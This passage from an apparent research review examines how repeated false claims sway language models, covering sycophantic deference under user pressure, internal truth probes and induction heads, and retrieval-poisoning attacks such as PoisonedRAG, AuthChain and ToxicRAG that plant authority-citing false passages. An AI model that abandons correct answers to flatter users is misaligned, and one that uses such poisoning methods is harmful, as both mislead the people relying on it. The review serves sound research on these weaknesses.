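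Every extra message in the repetition condition added another statement of the claim, another sign that the user was dissatisfied, and more text between the model's original answer and the next check. If familiarity causes the change, the number of statements should matter and the user's tone should not. If deference causes it, tone should matter even when the number of statements stays the same. If the length of the context weakens the earlier answer, neutral messages of the same length should have as large an effect.

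The hidden check removes only one form of deference, in which the model agrees in its reply but keeps its answer. This happened in between a quarter and nearly half of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the question set. But the conversation, including the user's insistence, was still in the model's context window during the check, so the model could defer there as well.

In a further test on yes/no questions, Xu and colleagues compared repeating a false statement over up to ten conversation turns with listing five or ten copies of it under the heading "Learn the following". The list misled ChatGPT much more often than even the ten-turn conversation did. The list involved no dissatisfied user, but its heading was an instruction, so ChatGPT may have given the listed answer to comply rather than because familiarity made it seem true. The list also left out ChatGPT's own replies, in which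 it could have defended the correct answer.

### Equal repetition under different kinds of pressure

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in two wordings. By this test, each small model knew between 22 and 313 of 1,500 questions. The user then repeated one false answer in four messages: a contradiction, a confident assertion, an insistence and an appeal to a trusted reference. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions it knew, and Qwen 3.5 4B on 82.6%. Each message also added a different kind of pressure, so these figures don't show how much each repetition contributed.

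A separate control varied the placement of the four pressure sentences, which came one per message, all in the last message or all in the first. The researchers scripted both sides of the conversation, with neutral assistant replies such as "I have noted that statement", and the model answered only once, at the end. Strings of scrambled words kept every version the same length. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer.

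| Model | Questions | One sentence per message | All in the last message | All in the first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 110 | 46.4% | 19.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 105 | 65.7% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 80 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 18.8% |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of recency, since the same block of sentences appears either just before the question or several messages earlier. Moving the block to the end raised DeepSeek's rate by 54 points and Qwen's by 8, but did not raise Llama's. Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of spreading the pressure out, because both versions end with a pressure sentence. Spreading it out raised Qwen's rate by 27.3 points. Llama's rate rose by 9.5 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and DeepSeek's did not rise.

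All three versions mention the false answer equally often, so the control cannot measure the effect of more repetition. It does show that the number of mentions is a poor predictor of the outcome, since four mentions misled Qwen on 11% or 46% of questions, depending on the version. Length cannot explain these gaps. But no version contained filler without a false claim, so the control cannot measure how often length alone makes a model lose its answer. The filler was also not quite neutral, because its scrambled words included "evidence", "authority" and "correction".

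Other evidence makes length an unlikely cause. In a set of politer conversations, Llama adopted a false answer in 47 cases. It answered correctly in 24 of them when the researchers asked the question again immediately, and in 33 when they asked after five unrelated exchanges. The extra text seems to have weakened the recent false claim more than the older correct answer, though 47 cases are too few to be sure.

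Tone had a large effect even when the false answer appeared only once. Dutta and colleagues compared a blunt statement that the model was wrong and should answer again with 12 other wordings, ranging from "I might be misremembering" to a claim of expertise. On average, the other wordings reduced adoption of the false answer by 13 points for Qwen, 22 for Llama and 29 for DeepSeek. Each estimate rests on only 23 to 37 questions, but familiarity with the claim cannot explain the difference because the number of mentions was constant.

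The most direct test of deference used 115 conversations in which a model had already adopted the false answer. The researchers replaced the user's pressure with a plain statement of the same falsehood and asked the question again. With all the pressure replaced, Llama gave the false answer in 26 of 52 cases, compared with 37 when the pressure remained. A stricter analysis put the contribution of social pressure at 14.4 points, which was no longer significant after correction. Qwen and DeepSeek rarely repeated the false answer in either version. Pressure may therefore explain part of Llama's behaviour, but Llama still gave the false answer in half the cases without it, and either familiarity or copying could explain those.

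How the conversation presented the claim mattered more. In 167 conversations, the researchers kept the false answer in the same positions but presented it either as an assertion or as an explicitly unverified quotation. Qwen and Llama together gave the false answer 70 times after assertions and 13 times after quotations, and most of the difference came from Llama. Labeling the quotation as unverified also warns the model, so this comparison does not isolate deference, but it shows that an equally familiar claim can be much less persuasive.

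Another result is better explained by deference than by familiarity or length. After the models had adopted a false answer, a true correction from the user, given without evidence, restored the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user repeated a false correction and included a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly in only 24 cases. They mostly followed the user's latest claim, regardless of the evidence provided with it.

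### What remains after a model gives way

A model that changes its answer under pressure has not necessarily made a lasting change in what it treats as true. Dutta and colleagues saved each conversation when the model adopted the false answer, then told the model to set aside the user's claims and answer from its own knowledge. Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the correct answer in 185 of 199 cases, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in all 62. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 24 of 300, although it answered 267 of the same questions correctly in a new conversation.

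Qwen and the DeepSeek model seem to be deferring to the user when they adopt the false answer, because they drop it when the instructions change. Llama kept the false answer longer, and its own earlier reply seems to be part of the reason. In 46 Llama conversations, the model gave 7 correct answers with the full conversation in place, and 9 when the user's last message was replaced with neutral text but the model's false reply was kept. It gave 20 correct answers when both the message and the reply were deleted, and 42 in a new conversation.

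These counts come from an early run. After the researchers corrected the order of the fields in the required output, the model gave 16 correct answers in the full conversation instead of 7, but it still gave 41 in a new conversation. Small differences between conditions are therefore unreliable, but the large gap remained. A model may thus also give false answers because it stays consistent with its own earlier statement, a cause that experiments with documents alone usually avoid.

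Discarding the conversation whenever an answer changes is a poor remedy. The researchers tried a rule that asked the question again in two new conversations and kept the answer only if the two agreed. It removed the 2 false answers out of 200 that had persisted, but reduced correct responses to genuine corrections from 163 out of 200 to none.

### Falsehoods that a question takes for granted

When a user repeats a false answer to a direct question, the model has a chance to disagree each time. A falsehood can also enter a conversation as an assumption, as when someone asks which parks are best for seeing the leopard, the fastest land animal.

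Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English text. They put one falsehood about each of 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, Minerva accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva accepted it for between one and four facts.

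A single unchallenged mention was therefore much more effective than an open assertion. But leaving a premise uncorrected is weaker evidence of belief than giving a wrong answer, since the model may just have answered the question it was given. Similarly, the illusory truth effect in humans almost disappears when people judge a statement's truth as they first read it. In both cases, asking whether a claim is true seems to bring prior knowledge to bear on it.

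Davide and Collovà also found that the false premise overrode the correct answer without erasing it from the model. In 25 cases, Minerva repeated the falsehood even though a readout of its internal activity ranked the correct word highly. Removing the part of that activity associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, while removing a random direction restored it in none.

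Larger and newer models have a similar weakness. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. Others mentioned it in passing, in a student's request for study resources or a professor's request for papers. Most of the models objected less often to the requests than to the direct questions, though the gap was small for two Qwen 3.5 models. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the responses to requests contained an objection, and those often also included praise or confirmation.

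Both studies presented each falsehood only once. Repeating a presupposition throughout a long conversation would be a useful test of familiarity, because the model would see the claim more often without the user insisting on it or asking the model to defend its view.

### Whether knowledge blocks the effect or delays it

Prior knowledge weakens the effect of repetition. Xu and colleagues found that the correct answers Llama-2-7B kept through four turns of conversation tended to be those it had initially given higher probabilities. Even the probabilities of these answers fell after the first false statement, so a model can become less certain without changing its answer. Gemma's truth ratings of claims it had rejected also moved towards uncertainty.

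On some questions, knowing the correct answer only delayed a model's change to a wrong one. ChatGPT kept its correct answer after the first false statement on 58% to 73% of the questions in the table above, but by the fourth turn it had changed some of those answers. Among the correct answers that Llama-2-7B still gave after four turns, some had a higher probability than after one turn and others had a lower one. Each time a model rebuts the user, it adds its own statement of the truth, and any evidence it gives, to the context window. A conversation with a model that keeps rebutting the user may therefore repeat the truth as often as the falsehood.

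Larger models often resist better, but not always. The table shows the share of known questions on which each model adopted the false answer under the four-message script used by Dutta and colleagues. The smaller models ran locally and answered the full set of 1,500 questions, while the larger ones ran on outside servers and answered a separate set of 300.

| Model | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|
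| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.6% |

On the 78 questions that all three Qwen 3.5 models knew, the rate fell by 44.9 points from the smallest model to the largest. The two Llama models did not differ. Among the larger models, the bigger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS did better than the smaller one by 7.1 points on shared questions, while the two Gemma models were about equal. These mixed results fit the weak relation between model size and belief change that Naphade found in GroupQA.

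Newer versions are not always better either. Qwen 3.8 has the same number of parameters as Qwen 3.6, yet it adopted the false answer 15.8 points more often on shared questions. The much larger gap between the local and hosted models is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. The local models also ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off where possible, while some of the hosted models used a little reasoning.

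None of these experiments shows that knowledge blocks the effect completely. The tests of GPT-4 and the hosted models ran for at most four turns, and the ten-turn test used only ChatGPT. A low rate after four turns could mean that a model's resistance lasts or that the effect takes more turns to appear.

In a conversation reported in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 at first resisted the claim that the earth is flat, then accepted it after the user made the disagreement a matter of personal trust. The belief that the earth is round should be hard to dislodge, since navigation, time zones and astronomy all depend on the earth's shape. The model may only have been playing along, and one conversation cannot show how often this happens. Because the model changed its answer after an emotional appeal, the answer is poor evidence that repetition had made a flat earth seem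 more likely.

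## What repetition does to a model's word probabilities and internal states

Repetition might change a model's answer by making a claim seem true or only by making its words easier to produce. The answer alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers can look for the difference in the model's word probabilities and in its internal activity while it processes the claim.

### Word probability as fluency

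A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The fastest land animal is the", a good model should give "cheetah" a high probability, "leopard" a much lower one and "of" almost none. The surprisal of a token is

surprisal = −log₂(probability),

so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits.

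Surprisal can serve as a proxy for fluency because it predicts how hard people find a text to read. People spend longer on words with high surprisal, and *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses surprisal to measure processing difficulty when comparing models with human readers.

Language models' predictions resemble people's much less once a text repeats. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short passages two to four times, one word at a time, and stopped them at intervals to guess the next word. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, made the same predictions. On one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was 0.87 in the first presentation, 0.24 in the second and 0.05 in the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after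 a single presentation.

### How a repeated phrase becomes probable

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why models get stuck repeating a sentence. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". In a model with 750 million parameters, a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the probabilities rose almost continuously until they levelled off. The researchers called this self-reinforcement.

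In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The first row of the worked example below uses the measured 0.03. The other rows assume, for illustration, that each earlier occurrence multiplies the odds by ten.

| Earlier occurrences | Odds of "A" | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
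|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 3% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 24% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 76% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 31 | 97% | 0.05 |

Each repetition multiplies the odds that a word comes next, just as each new independent source multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If "Answer is A" has appeared three times in a text, it will probably appear again, whether or not A is right. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had occurred in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to recur. A model that raises the probability of a repeated word has therefore learned something correct about text. It makes a mistake only if it treats the higher probability as evidence that the claim is true.

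This effect also occurs with implausible text. In the larger models that Yan and colleagues tested, even strings of random words approached a probability of 1 after ten copies, though Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a higher initial probability gained more from repetition.

### One clause later

These experiments measured probability at the point where the repeated text would continue, whereas a question about a document comes later and in different words. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) tested whether this difference matters by repeating a single noun up to 30 times and measuring its probability either immediately afterwards or inside a new sentence. The probability rose and levelled off immediately afterwards, but usually rose and then fell inside a new sentence.

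| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability after 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Wang's main result is that the probability fell from its peak in all 13 models. The measure, each word's highest probability minus its probability at 30 copies, cannot be negative, because the highest value is chosen from counts that include 30. The average curves are better evidence, and they began to fall before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models.

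Thirty copies of one noun are very unlike an ordinary set of documents, but the experiment shows that a phrase can be almost certain as a continuation while its key word gains much less probability in a later sentence. It also suggests why each added copy has less effect. In the models that predict text from left to right, total attention to the repeated block grew with the number of copies, but attention to each copy shrank.

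### The components that copy

Most of the copying comes from attention heads, components that determine how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described a type called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

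Later work confirmed that induction heads cause copying, but found that other components and the sentence itself also matter. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on predicting artificial sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, could matter as much for copying as the strongest induction head in the same layer. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended to a repeated item in one kind of sentence but not in a matched control.

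Researchers have not settled whether repetitive training text or the copying circuits better explain repetition loops. The two explanations are compatible, since training produces the circuits. However, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the causal experiments used a few models trained for the purpose and did not compare many independently trained ones.

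Deference to a user seems to involve different components than copying does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion to the answer. None of them was among the seven heads, out of 1,024, that met both criteria for induction heads. The ten heads also carried opinions that described an answer without using any of its words. This supports treating deference and copying as separate causes of a changed answer, at least in this model.

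### Exact copies, paraphrases and the answer word

A paraphrase breaks the pattern that an induction head follows when it continues an exact copy. But models can also copy meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When copying the word, a token induction head attends to the next piece, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where information about the whole word tends to be.

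The researchers then disabled each type in turn. Without the strongest token induction heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without the concept induction heads, it got worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. When they disabled 32 token induction heads and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia.

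Exact copies should therefore raise a claim's probability through both routes, and paraphrases through the concept route and any words they share. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of shared words by keeping two tokens of a sequence fixed and replacing the rest with random ones at each repetition. When the two tokens were adjacent, the model's probability for the second token, given the first, rose from 0 to about 0.4. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, whatever the distance.

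Paraphrases of a factual claim normally keep the answer word. "The leopard is the fastest land animal" and "No land animal outruns the leopard" both contain "land animal" and "leopard", so the association between them can still grow stronger. Only the second sentence puts "leopard" after "land animal", so it may be a better cue for a question that ends with those words. If a paraphrase replaced "leopard" with a description, much of this advantage should disappear. When Wang replaced the thirty copies of a noun with related words, the total probability of its synonyms rose to between 0.10 and 0.32 in four models, but the probability of the noun itself stayed between 0.012 and 0.031. It had been between 0.042 and 0.260 with the copies in place.

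Copying an answer word cannot explain every result in the earlier sections. GroupQA used yes/no questions, and the paragraphs that reversed a model's answer would seldom have contained "yes" or "no" as an answer to the question. The model must therefore have processed some of the text's meaning before answering. That processing could be a judgement that the claim is true or a simple tally of which side the text favours.

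### Truth or mere probability

Researchers look for a judgement of truth more directly by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They often score the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Repetition would raise the reading of a probe that measured only how probable a statement's words were. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020), an early proposal to judge truth by word probability, suggests giving a model relevant evidence and treating high perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal, as a sign that a claim is false. Repetition would defeat this method, because a false claim in the context lowers the perplexity of later copies.

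Probes on a model's internal activity separate true sentences from false ones better than probability does. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a test on true and false sentences with similar perplexity, in which the false ones were often slightly more probable. Accuracy varied by topic, but probes could still separate the two, so they must have used something other than probability.

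True and false statements are easiest to separate when the wording is familiar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made statements less probable by adding typos, translating them or using the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their usual form. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, in all four model families and with all three methods of measuring truth. This doesn't mean that probable statements are classified as true, and repeating a known falsehood could in principle make it easier to recognise as false.

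Probes would have the most trouble detecting a change in judged truth for claims that a model doesn't know, which are also the claims where repetition has the most room to change its answers. In the small models in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the AUC was 0.795 on facts that the models often knew and 0.656 on more ambiguous questions, and the activity for true and false statements overlapped when the facts were unknown.

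### Readings that move with the context

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how four models' internal activity differed between producing a true and a false completion, with and without a supporting or contradicting text. Adding the text usually widened the separation between true and false. It also changed the direction of the difference, more so when the text contradicted the model's prior knowledge. The study didn't vary how often the text stated a claim.

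*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger shifts. The researchers used general questions to train a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B, then replayed conversations in which the assistant made increasingly strange claims about its consciousness or about chakras. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its scores on general science questions barely changed. Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%.

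Familiarity is a poor explanation for these shifts. In one script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The text from each side only grew, so an effect of exposure should have accumulated instead of reversing. Long science-fiction stories also had much less effect than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings follow the role the model is playing, but they tested only a few conversations, and none isolated the effect of repeating a claim.

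A model may still represent the truth after a probe's reading shifts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that a probe trained only on contexts where the true answer is also the required answer may learn to detect the required answer. In a new context where the two differ, the probe fails even though the model's activity still contains the true answer. Including such contexts in the probe's training avoids this mistake.

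### Higher probability without higher judged truth

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closest to testing whether higher probability leads a model to judge a statement true. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and the user then sent one follow-up message. Tran measured the average probability of the answer's tokens, the output of a probe trained on the first answers, and the probability that the model called its own answer true in a forced choice. The table shows the average change in each measure.

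| User's follow-up | Word probability | Probe | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees and asks again | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Disagrees and gives a wrong answer | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disagrees and gives the right answer | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Asking the question again made the model's answer more probable, as self-reinforcement predicts, but hardly changed the model's judgement of whether it was true. The answer also became more probable in three of four other models, but the judgement moved by no more than 0.03 in any of the four. These results suggest that greater fluency alone doesn't make an answer seem truer to a model. However, the repeated claim was the model's own answer and had appeared only once before. Some judgements may also have started too close to 1 to rise.

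In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong, while the judged truth of the same answers rose by only 0.012. Tran concludes that the probe in this model follows the answer that the model keeps. An experimenter could easily have mistaken the rise in the probe's reading for an illusory truth effect inside the model. On questions left out of the probe's training, the rise held up in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in the other four models.

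In the third row of the table, Qwen replaced 30 correct answers with the user's wrong one, and judged truth on those questions fell by 0.845. It gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which fits copying or deference. This agrees with the finding that a related Qwen model usually dropped an adopted falsehood when told to answer from its own knowledge.

### An experiment that would connect them

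Nobody appears to have tested whether repeating someone else's claim makes a model judge it truer by making its words more probable. Griffin et al. and Bouleimen et al. collected only ratings.

A suitable experiment would place a false claim in the context zero, one, two or four times, with the usual controls for length and mere exposure. It would compare exact copies, paraphrases that keep the answer word, and paraphrases that replace it with a description. For each version, it would measure the claim's surprisal when it appeared again, the output of a probe trained on varied contexts, and the model's choice between "true" and "false".

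The most informative experiment would compare repeating a claim with repeating its denial, such as "It is false that the leopard is the fastest land animal." A denial contains all the words of the claim, so it should make them about as probable as an assertion would, but it is evidence against the claim. If the model rated the claim as more true after both assertions and denials, fluency would be the likely cause. If the rating rose after assertions and fell after denials, the model would be responding to the meaning of the text, and it would remain to test whether it treats copies as separate evidence.

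Disabling the token induction heads would test whether verbatim copying causes the rise in judged truth. If it does, that rise should shrink along with the rise in probability. A negative result would be harder to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that nearly all heads contribute something to copying, so disabling a few might leave most of the effect in place.

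## Repeated falsehoods in retrieval systems and on the open web

In the experiments covered so far, researchers chose the documents that a model saw. In a working retrieval system, a search component called the retriever chooses the few passages that best match the question, so a claim that exists in five wordings has five chances of being chosen. Repeated versions of a claim can therefore take places that other documents would have filled, and the repetition can then influence the model that reads the chosen passages.

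### How success grows with the number of planted passages

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied repeated falsehoods in retrieval systems as a security problem. They took 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, chose a wrong answer to each, and added false passages supporting that answer to a large collection. For Natural Questions, the collection held about 2.7 million genuine passages, and the system retrieved five passages per question. Adding five false passages per question was enough to make 96% of the retrieved passages false, and the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions.

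The researchers also controlled how many of the five retrieved passages were false. The table shows how often the system gave the wrong answer.

| False passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage among four genuine ones misled the system on about half of the questions, so much of the effect needs no repetition. The rest of the rise is hard to interpret because the total stayed at five, so every added false passage also removed a genuine one. By the last row, nothing in the context window contradicts the false answer, and a reader with no prior knowledge would be right to give it. The added passages were also reworded, not copied, so a later one may have succeeded because it stated the claim more convincingly.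 The rewordings in GroupQA had the same ambiguity.

Retrieving more passages helps, but less than one might expect. When the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them false, it still gave the wrong answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Many of the other passages probably didn't answer the question, so the false passages may have outnumbered the ones that gave the right answer.

### One passage that does the work of several

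A later paper, *One Shot Dominance* (2025), tests whether one false passage per question can be enough to mislead a model. Its method, AuthChain, writes a passage that covers every step needed to reach the answer and cites an authoritative institution. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it produced the wrong answer on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. A single PoisonedRAG passage averaged 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2% on the same sets.

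Compared with the results in the table above, one AuthChain passage had about the same effect as four plain passages on HotpotQA, three on MS MARCO and two on Natural Questions. The comparison is loose because the two studies tested different ranges of models.

An earlier paper, *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024), measured how much the content of a passage matters without repetition. Models were given false text about questions that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4 gave the false answer to 86.5% of HotpotQA questions when the text connected all the steps, and to 52.2% when a key piece was removed. For Llama2-13B, the rates were 78.2% and 76.9%. The shorter text also gave a model less to base an answer on, so persuasion doesn't account for all of GPT-4's gap.

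AuthChain cites an institution but doesn't claim that many sources agree. The passage in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as a recent correction that many authorities, 15 by default, have accepted. Lu, Li and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of the same three sets, again with one planted passage per question.

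| Single planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG passage | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| Claims the old answer is outdated | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The ranges cover the four models. The second row is the closest to a control for claimed agreement, because that passage also presents the false answer as an update but does not cite a long list of authorities. ToxicRAG outperformed it by 11 to 21 points on the first two datasets and by 0 to 4 on MS MARCO. The passages also differ in other ways, such as the invented reasons ToxicRAG gives for the change. Lu and colleagues found that attack success changed little when they varied the number of authorities from 5 to 25, but they did not test a version with none. If claimed agreement matters, its effect may level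 off by five authorities, which would fit the flattening seen elsewhere when claims repeat.

The retrieval collections were also far from realistic. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 false ones, so the average question had barely more than one genuine passage of its own. Nearly half of the passages the retriever returned were false, although many concerned other questions. The models often saw one false passage and one true one, rather than a false passage outnumbered by true ones. The MS MARCO collection had 9,139 genuine passages, and the retriever returned a planted passage for only 66% of questions. The models gave the false answer to 61% to 63% of all questions, which is nearly every question for which they received a planted passage.

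The differences between the methods in the table are uncertain. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG beat AuthChain by 88% to 83% with Llama-3-8B, but with 100 questions for each method, that gap is about one standard error. Each figure comes from a single run, and the methods may not have been tested on the same questions. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant or that the named authorities cause models to trust the passage.

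These studies show that the number of passages is a poor measure of how much false evidence a model will accept. They cannot isolate the effect of repetition, because the single-passage methods vary the wording, length, authority and completeness of the claim but always use one passage, and PoisonedRAG changes the number of false and genuine passages together. A cleaner test would keep the genuine passages fixed and replace irrelevant ones with copies, rewordings or independent reports of the false claim.

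### More documents behind a wrong answer

Wang, Prasad and colleagues came closer to this design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). Their dataset, RAMDocs, contains 500 questions that can have several right answers. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player and another for the professor. For one test, they took 200 questions with two right answers, each answer supported by one document, and added one to three documents that supported a wrong answer, without removing any genuine ones. They made the false documents by replacing the right answer in genuine web text with a plausible wrong one.

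The performance of two systems built on Llama-3.3-70B fell sharply as the number of false documents increased. One placed all the documents in a single prompt. The other, Astute RAG, groups documents by whether they agree with each other and with the model's own knowledge, then answers from the group it finds most reliable. Wang and colleagues report a 46% drop for each but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points.

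In a companion test, every document was true, but one correct answer was supported by a single document and the other by up to three. The first system's score fell by up to 8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. An uneven number of documents can therefore lower the score even when all of them are true, though by much less than false documents do.

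The scoring partly explains the large fall. A response counts as right only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one, so a model that gives both correct birth years but adds the false one fails. Each added document also lengthened the context, which may have contributed to the fall.

*One Shot Dominance* includes a similar test with more forgiving scoring, which counts an answer as right if it contains the correct one. When the false share of the documents rose from half to three quarters, the average accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o fell only from 79.6% to 72.8%. The models and questions also differed, but a system that mentions the false answer more often as it is repeated, while still giving the true one, would produce both results.

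The same study ran the test in reverse, adding correct documents alongside a false one. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, so prior knowledge favoured the correct answer. The table gives the average rate at which the three models adopted the false answer.

| Share of documents that were correct | Plain false document | False document with authority cues |
|---|---|---|
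| One half | 32% | 61% |
| Two thirds | 13% | 45% |
| Three quarters | 9% | 45% |

Adding more correct documents nearly eliminated the effect of a plain falsehood. When the falsehood carried an institution's name and a recent date, the correct documents helped at first, but adding more of them eventually stopped helping. Repeating the truth can therefore counter a falsehood, but only to a limited extent when the false document looks more authoritative than the correct ones.

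### Chatbots and the Pravda network

On the open web, nobody controls how many versions of a claim a chatbot can find. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish the same pro-Kremlin stories under many names and in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. NewsGuard put each story to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, about 33% repeated the false story, 48% rejected it and 18% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses linked to articles on the network's sites.

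Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their small audit of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references appeared mainly on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because good sources were missing, and found little evidence of manipulation through sheer volume.

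The 33% and 5% rates measure different things. NewsGuard used only stories that it knew the network had spread, and two of its three kinds of prompt steered chatbots towards the false story. The test of Minerva-7B showed that a model has more trouble correcting a falsehood when the prompt assumes it than when the prompt asks about it. NewsGuard's rate describes how chatbots respond to loaded questions about selected falsehoods, and neither rate estimates how often ordinary users receive false answers.

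Missing sources seem to be the better explanation for the references that Alyukov and colleagues found, but repetition could also contribute. Fifty versions of a false story could fill the search results on a topic with two good articles, but might not appear at all on a topic with hundreds. If missing sources were the whole explanation, one false article on a neglected topic would have as much effect as fifty. Neither audit can test this, because neither counted how many versions of each story were available to the chatbots.

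The audits also cannot separate the effects of web search from those of training. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found the story by searching. A false answer without a link could come from search or training, and repetition in training data may act differently from repetition in a context window.

### Removing duplicates

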